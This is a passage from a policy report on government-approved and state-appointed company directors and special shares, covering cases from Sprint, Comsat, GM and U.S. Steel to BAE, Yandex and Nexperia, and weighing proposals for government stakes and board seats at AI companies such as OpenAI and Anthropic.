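The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a separate body chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. It often makes the buyer sign a national security agreement, and Lawfare noted that many of these agreements require a "Security Director" whom the government must approve. This requirement can apply to companies that have no classified contracts.

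In 2013 the Japanese company SoftBank was buying 70% of Sprint, then the third-largest American mobile network, for $20.1 billion. Sprint provided services to the government, and officials worried about who would control its equipment. Connectivity Business reported that a national security agreement required the companies to recruit an independent director, a US citizen acceptable to the departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense. eWeek's *Sprint, Softbank Enter National Security Agreement, Move on to FCC* says instead that the departments would appoint the director themselves. Next TV's *SoftBank/Sprint Deal Clears CFIUS Review*, which draws on the same company filing, also says the departments would approve the director, and this is almost certainly right.

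Sprint chose Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who was the country's most senior military officer until 2011. According to The Hill's *Mike Mullen to serve as Sprint security director*, he was to oversee Sprint's compliance with the agreement and act as the government's contact on security. International Business Times' *Softbank's Sprint Takeover Clears Security Hurdle In Deal With US* describes a four-person security committee whose only board member would be the security director.

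The government's strongest powers over Sprint came from the agreement itself, not from Mullen's vote. Zeman (2013), in *Sprint Puts Admiral On Board to Oversee Security*, reported that the government could veto Sprint's purchases of network equipment, and that Sprint had to remove Chinese-made equipment from some affiliates by the end of 2014. On all other matters, Mullen was one director at a company that SoftBank controlled.

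Sprint's chief executive, Dan Hesse, had welcomed Mullen as "an admired leader with an impeccable record". In August 2014, about a year after the purchase, the board replaced Hesse with Marcelo Claure, who had founded a phone distributor that SoftBank controlled. The known reasons were commercial. Sprint was losing customers, and SoftBank had just given up its plan to merge Sprint with T-Mobile. There is no public sign that Mullen or the government influenced the choice. SoftBank had accepted a government-approved director but kept the power that Thomson-CSF had refused to give up.

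Dish Network, which was also trying to buy Sprint, publicly cited security as a reason to prefer its bid, saying that SoftBank was under foreign control and Dish was not. That was true, but Dish stood to gain a mobile network if officials accepted the argument.

### TikTok's US joint venture

In 2022, while negotiating with CFIUS, TikTok offered to put American users' data in a separate subsidiary whose directors would all need the government's approval. Officials decided they could not rely on the plan, partly because they doubted they could detect violations in such a large and complicated system. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the American business or see it banned.

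The announced terms of the TikTok joint venture that took over in January 2026 do not give the US government the right to choose or approve directors, although early reports said it would choose one. The full agreements are not public. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each own 15% of the venture, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. Most of the seven directors are Americans, including several from the investors. TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, is also a director, and Adam Presser, another TikTok executive, runs the venture.

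By that standard, TikTok's US venture is a poor example of a company with government-approved directors. The US government used its influence earlier, when it decided which buyers and ownership split it would accept. Although the deal was meant to reduce Chinese influence, it gave a stake and a board seat to MGX, a fund chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates.

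### How well do the arrangements work?

The security committee is meant to protect secrets while the full board oversees the business, but many decisions belong to both, such as whether to share a computer network with the parent company. One director told Verstein that his $2 billion company had spent $30 million to keep an unclassified contract from indirectly undermining its classified ones.

The most relevant failure appears in a 1996 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which found that one company had hired a proxy holder as its chief executive, at almost six times what he earned as a proxy holder. This broke the agreement, but the Pentagon's security agency did not notice at first, and he remained a proxy holder after it did. The government had approved him because he was independent of the company, but he came to depend on it for most of his pay. Nothing suggests that officials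 wanted him to run the company.

A second audit, in 2005, found a proxy holder whose consulting firm did substantial business with the foreign investor. BAE withheld security audits from the government for two years while it worked on the F-35 fighter jet, claiming the audits were privileged. In all these cases, the approved directors or their company had become too close to the owner's commercial interests. Verstein does not report any case of a director using the position to install an agency's preferred candidate as chief executive, but the government keeps the companies' and directors' names secret, so outsiders might never learn of one.

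Inspection results are mixed. In 2011, 1.7% of contractors under foreign influence received one of the two lowest security ratings, against 0.7% of other contractors. In 2014, about 19% of contractors under foreign influence earned a "commendable" rating, slightly above the 17% for the whole industry in 2012. Inspectors watch foreign-owned companies more closely, so neither result is strong evidence about the directors.

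GAO estimates that the agency covers 90 to 95% of America's classified contracts. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* reports that the agency found 815 violations and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities in more than 4,600 reviews in fiscal year 2025. Those figures include contractors with no foreign owner.

CFIUS agreements have failed too. T-Mobile, which has a German parent, bought Sprint in 2020 under such an agreement. In 2024 CFIUS announced that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data in 2020 and 2021 and for reporting some incidents late. T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger. The company had a security director on its board at the time, but a director who attends a few meetings a year is unlikely to spot a faulty data system.

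Job security also protects weak directors. People in the industry told Verstein about a former general or admiral who couldn't use a laptop, and another whose jargon only his assistant understood. In 2018 the agency proposed judging candidates against the needs of the whole board and valuing experience beyond national security, according to Crowell & Moring's *DSS Initiative to Adopt a More Holistic Evaluation of FOCI Boards* (2018). A director who understands only security can warn colleagues that a chief executive is careless with secrets but can't judge whether a replacement could run the business.

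### What carries over to an AI company

The clearance rules apply unchanged to an American-owned AI company. If OpenAI itself holds classified information, someone accountable for running that work must have a clearance. If the government refused Sam Altman a clearance, OpenAI could move the work to a subsidiary under a cleared manager, which would be much less disruptive than replacing him. The threat of refusing a clearance would put even less pressure on Anthropic while its designation as a supply-chain risk keeps it out of military systems.

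An AI company could also copy the security committee and the rule that protects the security officer from dismissal by management. Neither requires a government-approved director. They would give the board a source of information about the chief executive that the chief executive does not control.

The case for approved directors is harder to apply to AI companies. These directors exist to keep foreign owners from gaining access to American secrets. At a company without a foreign owner, a director whom only the Pentagon could remove would be protected from the company's own stockholders, or from a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Pentagon may also be a customer in a dispute with the chief executive, as it was with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and would then have a say over which directors judge that executive.

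Verstein argues that the scheme should also be available for some American-owned contractors, because foreign customers can influence a company as much as foreign shareholders. His example is Boeing, which earned more than half its revenue abroad. The leading AI companies also sell worldwide. But he considers the arrangements too costly for most cases and would use them less often overall. The inspection results also give little reason to think that approved directors would make an AI company safer.

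A company with no foreign owner can still have foreign investors. SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and MGX has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint OpenAI's directors, so SoftBank's shares don't let it choose one, and a board resolution would probably satisfy the rules.

In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending the foreign-ownership checks to defence contracts that involve no classified work, as Venable's *Foreign-Owned Defense Firms Take Note* (2026) explains. The checks could also cover ordinary commercial products if a senior official saw a security risk. The notice, Federal Register's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026), drew 36 comments before the July deadline. Under such a rule, an AI company that sold the Pentagon only an unclassified office chatbot might have to show who can influence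 its board. If it had a powerful foreign shareholder, it might have to accept an outside director to keep the contract.

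## What happens when a state appoints directors or holds a special share?

When a director needs government approval, the Pentagon can reject a candidate, but the company or its owner still picks the candidates. Some states go further by choosing directors themselves or holding a special share, often called a golden share, which gives the holder particular vetoes or appointment rights. President Trump has had both powers at U.S. Steel since June 2025, and other governments have used similar arrangements at a search engine, a video app and a maker of fighter jets. The arrangements differ most in whether they let the state decide who runs the company.

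### How special shares work

A company's charter can create a class of stock that contains a single share and give that share rights no other stock has. A state that holds such a share usually pays a token price or nothing for it, and normally receives no profits from it. The share's power comes from a clause that forbids the company to do certain things, or to change certain rules, without the holder's consent. The other stockholders cannot vote to remove that clause, even if they own all the rest of the company.

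Most special shares let the state veto a few events, such as a foreign takeover or the sale of a strategic factory. A minister who can block the sale of a shipyard can't use that veto to hire its next manager. The right to appoint directors gives the state much broader influence over a company.

Britain popularized special shares in the 1980s, when it sold many state companies and wanted some protection against unwelcome buyers. They are more common in Europe than in the United States, according to S&P Global. It quotes David Plotinsky, a former acting chief of foreign investment reviews at the Justice Department, as saying that it is not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews.

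European judges have limited special shares because they can deter investors from other countries. In 2003 the European Court of Justice struck down Britain's special share in BAA, which ran Heathrow airport. A year earlier it had accepted Belgium's special shares in two gas companies. The Belgian minister could object only after the company had made a decision, and had to do so within a short deadline and for reasons of energy supply. The company could challenge the objection in court.

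The table puts five questions to each arrangement. The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia has two rows because a minister and a court acted there separately.

| Company | What right does the state have? | Who uses it? | Does it reach the chief executive? | How does it handle conflicts of interest? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comsat, US satellites, 1962 | Three of fifteen directors | The president, with the Senate's consent | Three votes of fifteen | Presidents chose private citizens | The board chose its own officers; the special rules ended in 2000 |
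| General Motors, US cars, 2009 | A lender's conditions, then 60.8% of the shares | The Treasury | Yes, directly and then through the board | Private citizens as directors; a promise to stay out of daily business | One chief executive resigned at the Treasury's request; the new board replaced the next |
| U.S. Steel, 2025 | One director, and vetoes over listed decisions | President Trump; Treasury and Commerce under later presidents | One vote, and a citizenship rule | No published recusal rule | The company dropped a plan to stop work at a mill |
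| BAE Systems, British arms, 1985 | Consent to changes in certain company rules | The business secretary | Nationality only | No government nominee | No known use against a chief executive |
| Yandex, Russian internet, 2019 | Vetoes, and two directors | A foundation outside the government | Temporary control of the top job at the Russian subsidiary | A mixed board of academics, business figures and Yandex managers | The founder left after EU sanctions; the business was sold in 2024 |
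| ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary, 2021 | 1% of the shares and one of three directors | Funds linked to the internet regulator and other state bodies | In the subsidiary, not the parent | No published rule | No known removal |
| Nexperia, minister's order, 2025 | Blocking harmful decisions | The economics minister | Not directly | Separate from the court case | Suspended after seven weeks |
| Nexperia, court measures, 2025 | Suspending directors and moving voting rights | Judges in Amsterdam | Yes | An independent court | The chief executive remains suspended |

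### Comsat's presidential directors

Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) to build a commercial satellite network. Levin (1965), in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, called the law a compromise, since Congress had refused both to hand the system to the telephone companies alone and to let the government own or run it. As part of the compromise, the president would appoint some of the directors, but not all. Lee Loevinger, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told an interviewer for COMSAT History that he suggested this when the bill had nearly stalled in the Senate. He thought it had probably done as much as anything else to break the deadlock.

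The US *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* let the president appoint three of the fifteen directors, for three-year terms. The telephone and telegraph companies that held stock elected six directors, and the other stockholders elected six. The board elected its chair every year and hired the officers, whom it could dismiss at any time. To replace the chief executive at a full meeting, the president's three directors would have needed five other directors' votes.

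By contrast, the president appointed the entire first board. These "incorporators" served until the stockholders held their first annual meeting. The Senate had not confirmed them, so John F. Kennedy appointed them while it was in recess. He wrote in *Letter to the Incorporators of the Communications Satellite Corporation* (Kennedy, 1962) that they were not officers or employees of the United States but would need to keep in close contact with government agencies.

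According to COMSAT History, Comsat's first two top executives joined in early 1963, under these directors. Leo Welch, an oil executive, became chair and chief executive. Joseph Charyk, who had been under secretary of the Air Force, became president. Charyk had also been the first director of the National Reconnaissance Office, the US spy satellite agency whose existence the government kept secret until 1992. James McCormack, a retired Air Force general, succeeded Welch in 1965.

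A board that a president had chosen thus hired a man who had done secret government work to help lead a private company. But in 1963 almost every American who knew how to run a satellite programme had learned it from the armed forces or NASA, and there is no evidence that Kennedy told the directors whom to hire. When McCormack got his job, stockholders were already electing four-fifths of the board.

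Later presidents did not give the three seats to generals or officials. Lyndon Johnson first chose Frederic Donner, the head of General Motors, George Meany, the trade union leader, and Clark Kerr, the president of the University of California. People like these had little to gain from pleasing a government agency. Donner was still on the board eleven years later, when Gerald Ford reappointed him (White House, 1975).

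The conflict of interest that worried people at the time was commercial. The telephone companies on Comsat's board also owned undersea cables, which competed with satellites. Ted Westfall, another interviewee of COMSAT History, answered "Oh, no question about it" when asked whether their seats were a conflict.

The US government had better ways to control Comsat than appointing three directors. The Federal Communications Commission approved the technical design of the company's satellites and its new issues of stock. According to GAO, three agencies gave Comsat instructions when it represented the United States in the international organisation that ran the network. With these powers, the president had little need for votes on the board. Congress lifted the special rules in 2000, and Lockheed Martin bought the company that year.

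### General Motors and the Treasury's money

In March 2009 the US government removed the chief executive of General Motors in a single meeting, although it owned no voting shares in the company and had no seat on its board. GM was running out of cash. In December 2008 the Bush administration had lent it $13.4 billion on condition that it produce a convincing plan to survive, and the Obama administration had until the end of March to accept or reject that plan.

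On 27 March, Steven Rattner, who led the Treasury's team on the car industry, met GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, and asked him to step aside. By Rattner's account, Wagoner had earlier offered to go if it would help. Three days later, Barack Obama announced that GM's plan was inadequate and that the government would fund the company for another 60 days while it wrote a better one. The chief operating officer, Fritz Henderson, replaced Wagoner.

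GM's directors had publicly backed Wagoner only months before. They could legally have kept him, but the Treasury could then have refused to lend any more, and GM would have gone bankrupt with no one to finance it. Their duty was to the company, which needed the money far more than it needed him. The government's power to remove Wagoner came from its lending, and his removal is the clearest documented case of an American government choosing to oust a chief executive.

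GM went bankrupt anyway on 1 June, under a plan the Treasury had drawn up and paid for. In July a new company bought the good parts of the business. The Treasury owned 60.8% of the new company and chose most of its directors, who came from private life rather than the Treasury. The administration said it would vote on directors and on major events such as a merger, but stay out of daily management.

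The Treasury asked Ed Whitacre, the retired head of AT&T, to chair the new board. On 1 December 2009, the board pushed Henderson out after eight months as chief executive, and Whitacre took his place. A Treasury spokesman said the administration had not been involved. In September 2010, Whitacre handed over to Dan Akerson, another director the Treasury had chosen.

The denial may well be true, since Whitacre was impatient with Henderson and needed no instructions. But the episode shows how much a state can affect who leads a company by choosing directors and then leaving them alone. Two of GM's next chief executives came directly from the directors the Treasury had picked. A board like GM's previous one would probably have been more patient.

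GM's old stockholders lost everything, and its bondholders received a tenth of the new company. The company closed factories and cut tens of thousands of jobs, though far more people would have lost theirs if it had shut down. By the time the Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, it had got back about $39 billion of the $49.5 billion it had put into GM.

A government that owns most of a company has trouble proving that it had no part in the board's decisions. In November 2009, when the US government owned most of GM, the directors cancelled the sale of Opel, GM's German subsidiary, to a Canadian and Russian group. The German government had lent Opel €1.5 billion to keep it going until the sale, and Angela Merkel had spoken to Congress in Washington that day. German politicians were furious, and some blamed the White House, although the board had a good commercial reason to keep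 Opel because GM's finances were improving.

### A president's share in U.S. Steel

The US government got its special share in U.S. Steel in exchange for letting Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, buy the whole business for nearly $15 billion. The purchase needed a president's approval on security grounds. Joe Biden refused, but Donald Trump agreed in June 2025, once both companies had signed a national security agreement.

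U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, shift production or jobs abroad, or close factories, according to a list that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted (Fortune, 2025). The agreement also requires the chief executive and most board members to be US citizens. David Burritt, an American, remained chief executive after the sale.

Spotlight PA (2025) quotes an odd clause in the charter that requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while he is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. The White House answered that the share belonged to "whoever the president is", but under the clause the power passes to the two departments when the next president takes office. A president can give orders to both, so the practical difference may be small.

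The government threatened to use its veto within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the roughly 800 workers there. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Lutnick called Burritt and told him Trump would use the special share to stop this. The company reversed its decision without a formal veto, because Burritt knew he would lose.

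The share also comes with a seat on the board. In November 2025, Trump gave the seat to David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator, and the use of the vetoes to William Kimmitt, an under secretary in the same department (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). Each man keeps his role for as long as he is a government employee, unless Trump decides otherwise.

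Because of that last condition, Shapiro loses his seat at U.S. Steel if he loses his job at the Commerce Department. This ties him to the state more closely than anyone on the board of a leading AI laboratory. A superior who dislikes how he votes on the chief executive could remove him from the board by dismissing him from the department, without mentioning the vote.

Delaware courts normally expect the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary to run it for the benefit of its parent. On paper, Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, should therefore serve Nippon Steel's interests, although the security agreement and the rights attached to the president's share complicate this. Section 208, the conflict-of-interest law that also covers Paul Christiano, would seem to require Shapiro to get a waiver before working on anything at the department that affects U.S. Steel, including steel tariffs, which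 are an important part of the department's business.

One director can't choose the chief executive when Nippon Steel controls the rest of the board. But the government can use its vetoes to obstruct a chief executive it dislikes, by refusing consent for closures and transfers that any steelmaker sometimes needs. Nippon Steel would notice if Washington were more willing to cooperate with another candidate.

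The sellers did well because they received $55 a share in cash, which leaves Nippon Steel to bear any future cost of the vetoes. The steelworkers' union was disappointed with the deal, according to Fortune, even though the veto over closures protects many of its members for now.

### Britain's share in BAE Systems

BAE Systems, which makes submarines and fighter jets, is a closer match for a company with important military secrets, and Britain asks for much less there. The government kept one special £1 share when it sold the last of its ordinary stock in BAE's predecessor, British Aerospace, in 1985. The business secretary now holds that share, which carries no vote and no right to appoint directors. A representative can attend stockholders' meetings but can speak only about the special share.

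The share protects a few clauses in BAE's articles of association, the British equivalent of a charter. One prevents any foreign person or group from holding more than 15% of the votes. Others concern nationality. For many years the chief executive had to be a British citizen, but BAE has since loosened this rule with the government's consent. Now either the chief executive or the chair must be British, and British directors must make up the majority behind any board decision.

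These clauses exclude many candidates for the top job but leave the board free to choose among the rest. A minister who thought BAE's chief executive was incompetent could not use the special share to object. The company would listen if he objected on behalf of the government as its largest British customer, but that influence would come from the contract and would exist without the share.

These clauses favour a British boss, but BAE counts as a foreign owner in the United States, so US rules on classified information shut him out of part of the company.

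The special share mattered more when BAE tried to merge with EADS, the owner of Airbus, in 2012. The merger required changing the 15% limit, so Britain could block it, and France and Germany had powers of their own over EADS. The three governments could not agree on how much each should own or where the headquarters should be. The talks collapsed in October, mainly because of German objections. Executives at both companies wanted the merger, but many of BAE's stockholders opposed it, so the veto did not cost investors much this time. The veto did make BAE a difficult partner, since any company that wants to combine with it must also negotiate with the British state.

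### A foundation at Yandex and 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary

Yandex, Russia's leading search engine, gave vetoes to a new Public Interest Foundation that was formally not part of the state. Yandex's parent company was Dutch and listed on Nasdaq. In 2019 a member of the Russian parliament proposed a law to limit foreign ownership of important internet companies to 20%, and Yandex's shares fell sharply. In November the company proposed the foundation as an alternative, and he withdrew his bill the same day. The shares recovered much of what they had lost.

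The foundation took over a special share that state-controlled Sberbank had held since 2009. It could stop anyone from acquiring 10% or more of Yandex and block transfers of Russian users' data or of important technology. It also nominated two directors of Yandex's Dutch parent. Universities and business groups filled most of the seats on the foundation's board, and Yandex managers had three.

An emergency clause let the foundation temporarily replace the general director of the main Russian subsidiary if it decided that certain Russian interests were in danger. Few special shares give their holder such direct power over who runs a company. The arrangement let Yandex say, correctly, that the Kremlin had no seat on its board. But universities in Russia depend on the state for money and for their rectors' jobs, so refusing a request from it would have been risky for them.

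No public evidence shows that the foundation ever used this power. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, resigned as chief executive in June 2022 because the European Union had imposed sanctions on him after Russia invaded Ukraine. Nasdaq had already stopped trading in Yandex's shares, and thousands of employees left Russia. In 2024 the Dutch parent sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors for about 475 billion roubles (about $5 billion). Yandex had been worth around $30 billion before the war, and Russia required foreign sellers to accept a discount of at least half.

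The foundation had reassured investors for about two years. It didn't cause these losses, but it couldn't prevent them. What remained of the Dutch parent changed its name to Nebius and now rents out computers for AI, with Volozh in charge again.

In April 2021, three Chinese state bodies, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance for about 2 million yuan ($300,000). The subsidiary holds the licences for ByteDance's main Chinese apps, including Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The stake came with one of the subsidiary's three board seats, which went to Wu Shugang, an official of the regulator.

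ByteDance is a private company and has published little about the terms. According to press reports on the subsidiary's charter, the state's director votes on strategy, mergers and the appointment and pay of senior managers, and can choose the person in charge of censoring content. A similar stake in a subsidiary of Weibo, a listed social network, is better documented because Weibo had to tell its investors about it. The state's director at that subsidiary can veto certain decisions about content and some future fundraising.

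Wu cannot realistically recuse himself from every discussion that interests the regulator he works for, because it regulates everything the subsidiary does and he would never be able to attend. The seat was meant to put someone with this conflict on the board.

Three weeks after the purchase, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, announced that he would step down as chief executive of the whole group. Nobody has shown that officials told him to go, though the timing looks suspicious, and other Chinese founders also withdrew from public life that year, while the government was punishing technology companies. The 1% stake gives no vote in the parent company, which is registered in the Cayman Islands, and if officials wanted him gone, they had much stronger ways to tell him.

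ByteDance says the stake, which cost $300,000, has no effect on its business outside China. Foreign governments were not convinced. American politicians who wanted to force a sale of TikTok often cited Wu's seat, although the company whose board he sat on does not run TikTok.

### Nexperia's suspended chief executive

Nexperia makes basic chips for cars and household electronics. It grew out of the Dutch company Philips, has about 14,000 employees, and has belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech since 2019. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. Two institutions with different powers intervened at Nexperia, though news reports often describe this as the Netherlands seizing the company and removing Zhang.

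The economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, acted first, issuing an order on 30 September 2025 under a 1952 law that lets ministers secure essential goods for an emergency. He believed that Zhang was moving production equipment, money and technology to another company of his own. According to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament, the order let the state review and stop decisions that would harm Nexperia's production, knowledge or survival. It applied to the company, not to Zhang personally.

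The law firm Loyens & Loeff describes the order more broadly, as a one-year ban on any changes to assets, technology, operations or personnel. On that reading, the minister might have been able to block a new appointment, but he could not have made one himself.

Zhang lost his post through a court case that other Nexperia directors brought the next day. Dutch law allowed them to ask the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, to investigate the company, and the judges could take temporary measures if they saw good reason to doubt how it was being run. On 7 October the judges suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. Wingtech still owns the shares, but it can't use their votes to bring Zhang back.

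The judges had plenty of evidence about how Zhang managed Nexperia. DutchNews' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025) reports that he had told the company to buy $200 million of silicon wafers from another of his companies, although it needed only about a third of that amount. He had also dismissed several Dutch managers and replaced them with inexperienced people. The court said this "bordered on recklessness".

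The two interventions were legally separate but influenced each other. The Dutch state joined the court case to explain the minister's order. The court ordered a full investigation in February 2026, partly because Nexperia had stopped keeping its agreements with the ministry, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. The same document says the minister's order played no role in the decision.

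American officials had also told Dutch ones that it was "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced" if Nexperia wanted to escape US trade restrictions, according to minutes from 12 June 2025 that the court quoted. Karremans denied that any country had put pressure on him. That may be true of his own decision, and the wafers would have been a good reason to suspend Zhang in any case. But the threat of restrictions gave Nexperia's other directors a commercial reason to want him out. The US government got the result its officials had predicted, although it had no share in Nexperia, no seat on its board and no power under Dutch law.

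Karremans suspended his order on 19 November 2025 and Zhang did not return, which is the clearest sign that the order and Zhang's suspension were separate. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says that the government neither decided on the suspension nor was responsible for it. Wingtech had demanded Zhang's reinstatement as part of any deal to restart exports, as Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia’s Chinese Owner Demands Reinstatement of Ousted CEO* (2025) reported, but the minister could not have agreed to that.

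On 4 October China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, where workers cut and package most of the chips. Foreign carmakers ran short almost immediately, and some production lines stopped. China eased the restrictions in November, after talks with the United States. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a member of the Volt party said the minister had been right to see a need to intervene but complained that he had acted too hastily and without enough preparation.

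By then the company had split in two. Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Its income from ordinary business remained solid, at about $414 million. Wingtech has done much worse. Its shares lost more than 70% of their value in the first ten and a half months of 2026, and its revenue for the first nine months fell by 93%, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

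Both sides have taken the dispute to other courts. Wingtech is seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands under an investment treaty, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*, and has sued Nexperia in the Chinese city of Dongguan, where a court froze some of Nexperia's assets. Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of setting up a rival supply chain, according to Li (2026), *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*. Wingtech rejects the claim and accuses the court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

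On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or face fines of up to €300 million. It also let the officials it had appointed to Nexperia look for new investors. The officials deny that they want to expropriate Wingtech, but Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports Wingtech's claim that they had proposed it keep only the Chinese business and a minority stake in the rest. Wingtech plans to appeal. Fourteen months after a temporary measure, Zhang is still suspended, an interim chief executive runs the company, and Wingtech may never regain control.

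### Who chose the leaders, and who paid

There is no evidence that a minority of state-appointed directors removed a chief executive at any of these companies. Wagoner left because of a government loan and Zhang because of a court ruling, and neither had a government nominee on his board at the time. A state that is determined to replace someone generally has a faster method than winning a board majority. The government's nominees at GM did change the leadership, but they held most of the board seats.

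Minority directors are probably more useful to a state as a source of information. Shapiro can learn that U.S. Steel is considering closing a mill before anyone announces it, which lets the government object early. He can also learn that the directors are unhappy with the chief executive. He will probably pass this on to the department that employs him, whatever the confidentiality rules turn out to be.

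The narrowest design, BAE's, has caused investors the least trouble. They can read its few restrictions before they buy, and the restrictions have become looser over time. A broad power causes them more trouble because they have to guess how a government will use it. Intel's stockholders at least know that the government has promised to vote its stake as the board recommends, while Nippon Steel has to guess what future presidents will think of its factories.

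Employees' interests depend largely on whether they can leave. The workers at Granite City depended on a mill they couldn't move, so a veto that kept it open was valuable to them. Yandex's engineers could work in Belgrade or Amsterdam, and many did. People at AI laboratories are more like the engineers, and at OpenAI in 2023 their threat to leave quickly reversed the choice of chief executive. A government that imposed its own candidate on such a company might lose the staff and be left with only the offices and computers.

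Foreign governments react to what they think a state's board seat means. Beijing responded to a Dutch order and a Dutch court case as if they were a single decision, and Washington treated a 1% state stake in a subsidiary as control of TikTok. The confusion may have suited both governments. A company with customers in many countries therefore can't rely on the detailed terms of its charter to reassure them.

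How a state gives up its power matters too. The Treasury always meant to sell its GM shares and did so within five years, so later directors answered to ordinary stockholders. U.S. Steel's special share, which Lutnick called "perpetual", has no end date, and Nippon Steel can't remove it without the government's consent.

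## Should governments have seats on AI company boards?

The U.S. government got its shares in U.S. Steel and Intel when the companies involved needed something from it. In 2026 politicians and executives began to discuss public stakes in AI companies too. The discussion was mostly about giving ordinary people some of the money if AI makes a few companies immensely rich. Few of the plans would let a government vote on who runs the companies.

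| Plan | Stake | Votes and seats for the government | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders's bill | 50% of each large AI company | Full votes, and as many seats as they can win | Not passed; lapses in January |
| OpenAI's suggestion | 5% of each leading laboratory | None mentioned | No deal announced |
| Trump administration's interest | Voluntary stakes of no stated size | None mentioned | No plan published |
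| Anthropic's own fund | 5% of Anthropic, held by a company it owns | None | Announced in October, subject to stockholders' approval |

### Half of every large AI company

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June. It would cover any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics or large AI models. Each would pay a tax in new shares, enough to give the government half the company. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, halving each existing shareholder's percentage stake.

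The shares would go into a public fund. Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund a year would give every American more than $1,000.

A new commission inside the Treasury would vote the shares. The president would choose its seven members from lists, and the Senate would confirm them. One member would represent "public safety or national security interests", a seat that seems suited to a retired general. Under the bill, the Senate majority leader would draw up four of the lists and the Speaker of the House three. Both will be Democrats from January, although Sanders's office described the lists as bipartisan. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, which would give the other party some protection.

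The commission would have to put as many representatives on each board as its votes allowed. Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* had promised the government "equal representation" on boards, but owning half the shares doesn't reliably give a stockholder half the seats. At most large companies, whoever has a majority of the votes cast can fill every seat. Nvidia would fall under the bill because it sells AI chips. The commission would have exactly half of Nvidia's votes, and some of the other stockholders never vote, so it could elect the whole board. Its directors could then dismiss Jensen Huang without anyone else's support.

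At Anthropic the likely result is a stalemate. The company would have to hand over shares of every class in proportion, so the commission would get one Class T share, equal to the Long-Term Benefit Trust's, and one Class F share, equal to the founders'. Neither the Trust nor the commission could then fill the Trust's four seats alone, and under Delaware law the sitting directors would ordinarily stay until someone replaced them. The commission would probably win the other three seats over time, again because some public stockholders don't vote, but it would still need a fourth vote to remove Dario Amodei.

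The effect on OpenAI is harder to predict. If the Foundation's right to appoint directors belongs to a class of stock, the commission would get half of that class. If the right belongs to the Foundation by name, the commission might not be able to elect any directors, even with half of OpenAI's shares.

On any board they did join, the commission's representatives, unlike the other directors, would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the company's expense. Nobody could sue them for doing so. The statute would therefore settle the problem of divided loyalty that troubles Delaware's courts. National security is not one of the five goals, so a representative who wanted to remove a chief executive for an intelligence agency's sake would have to cite public safety instead, and could easily do so.

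Another part of the bill would make companies separate their AI business from everything else within 90 days. The AI business could not share a director with any organisation that isn't a large AI company. Read literally, this rule would force Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis, off Anthropic's board. It would probably also make Paul Nakasone choose between the boards of OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation.

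Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and the bill lapses when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats won both houses in November (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026), so Sanders could reintroduce it in a more receptive Congress, though Trump could still veto it.

Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for the Senate in Michigan, went slightly further. His campaign's plan, Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), calls for 50% of the board plus one under "Democratic Board Control" and cites Norway's seats at the oil company Equinor as a precedent. But Norway owns about two-thirds of Equinor and still keeps its ministers and civil servants off the board, so the example supports the case against government seats at least as well.

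### Smaller stakes, and Anthropic's alternative

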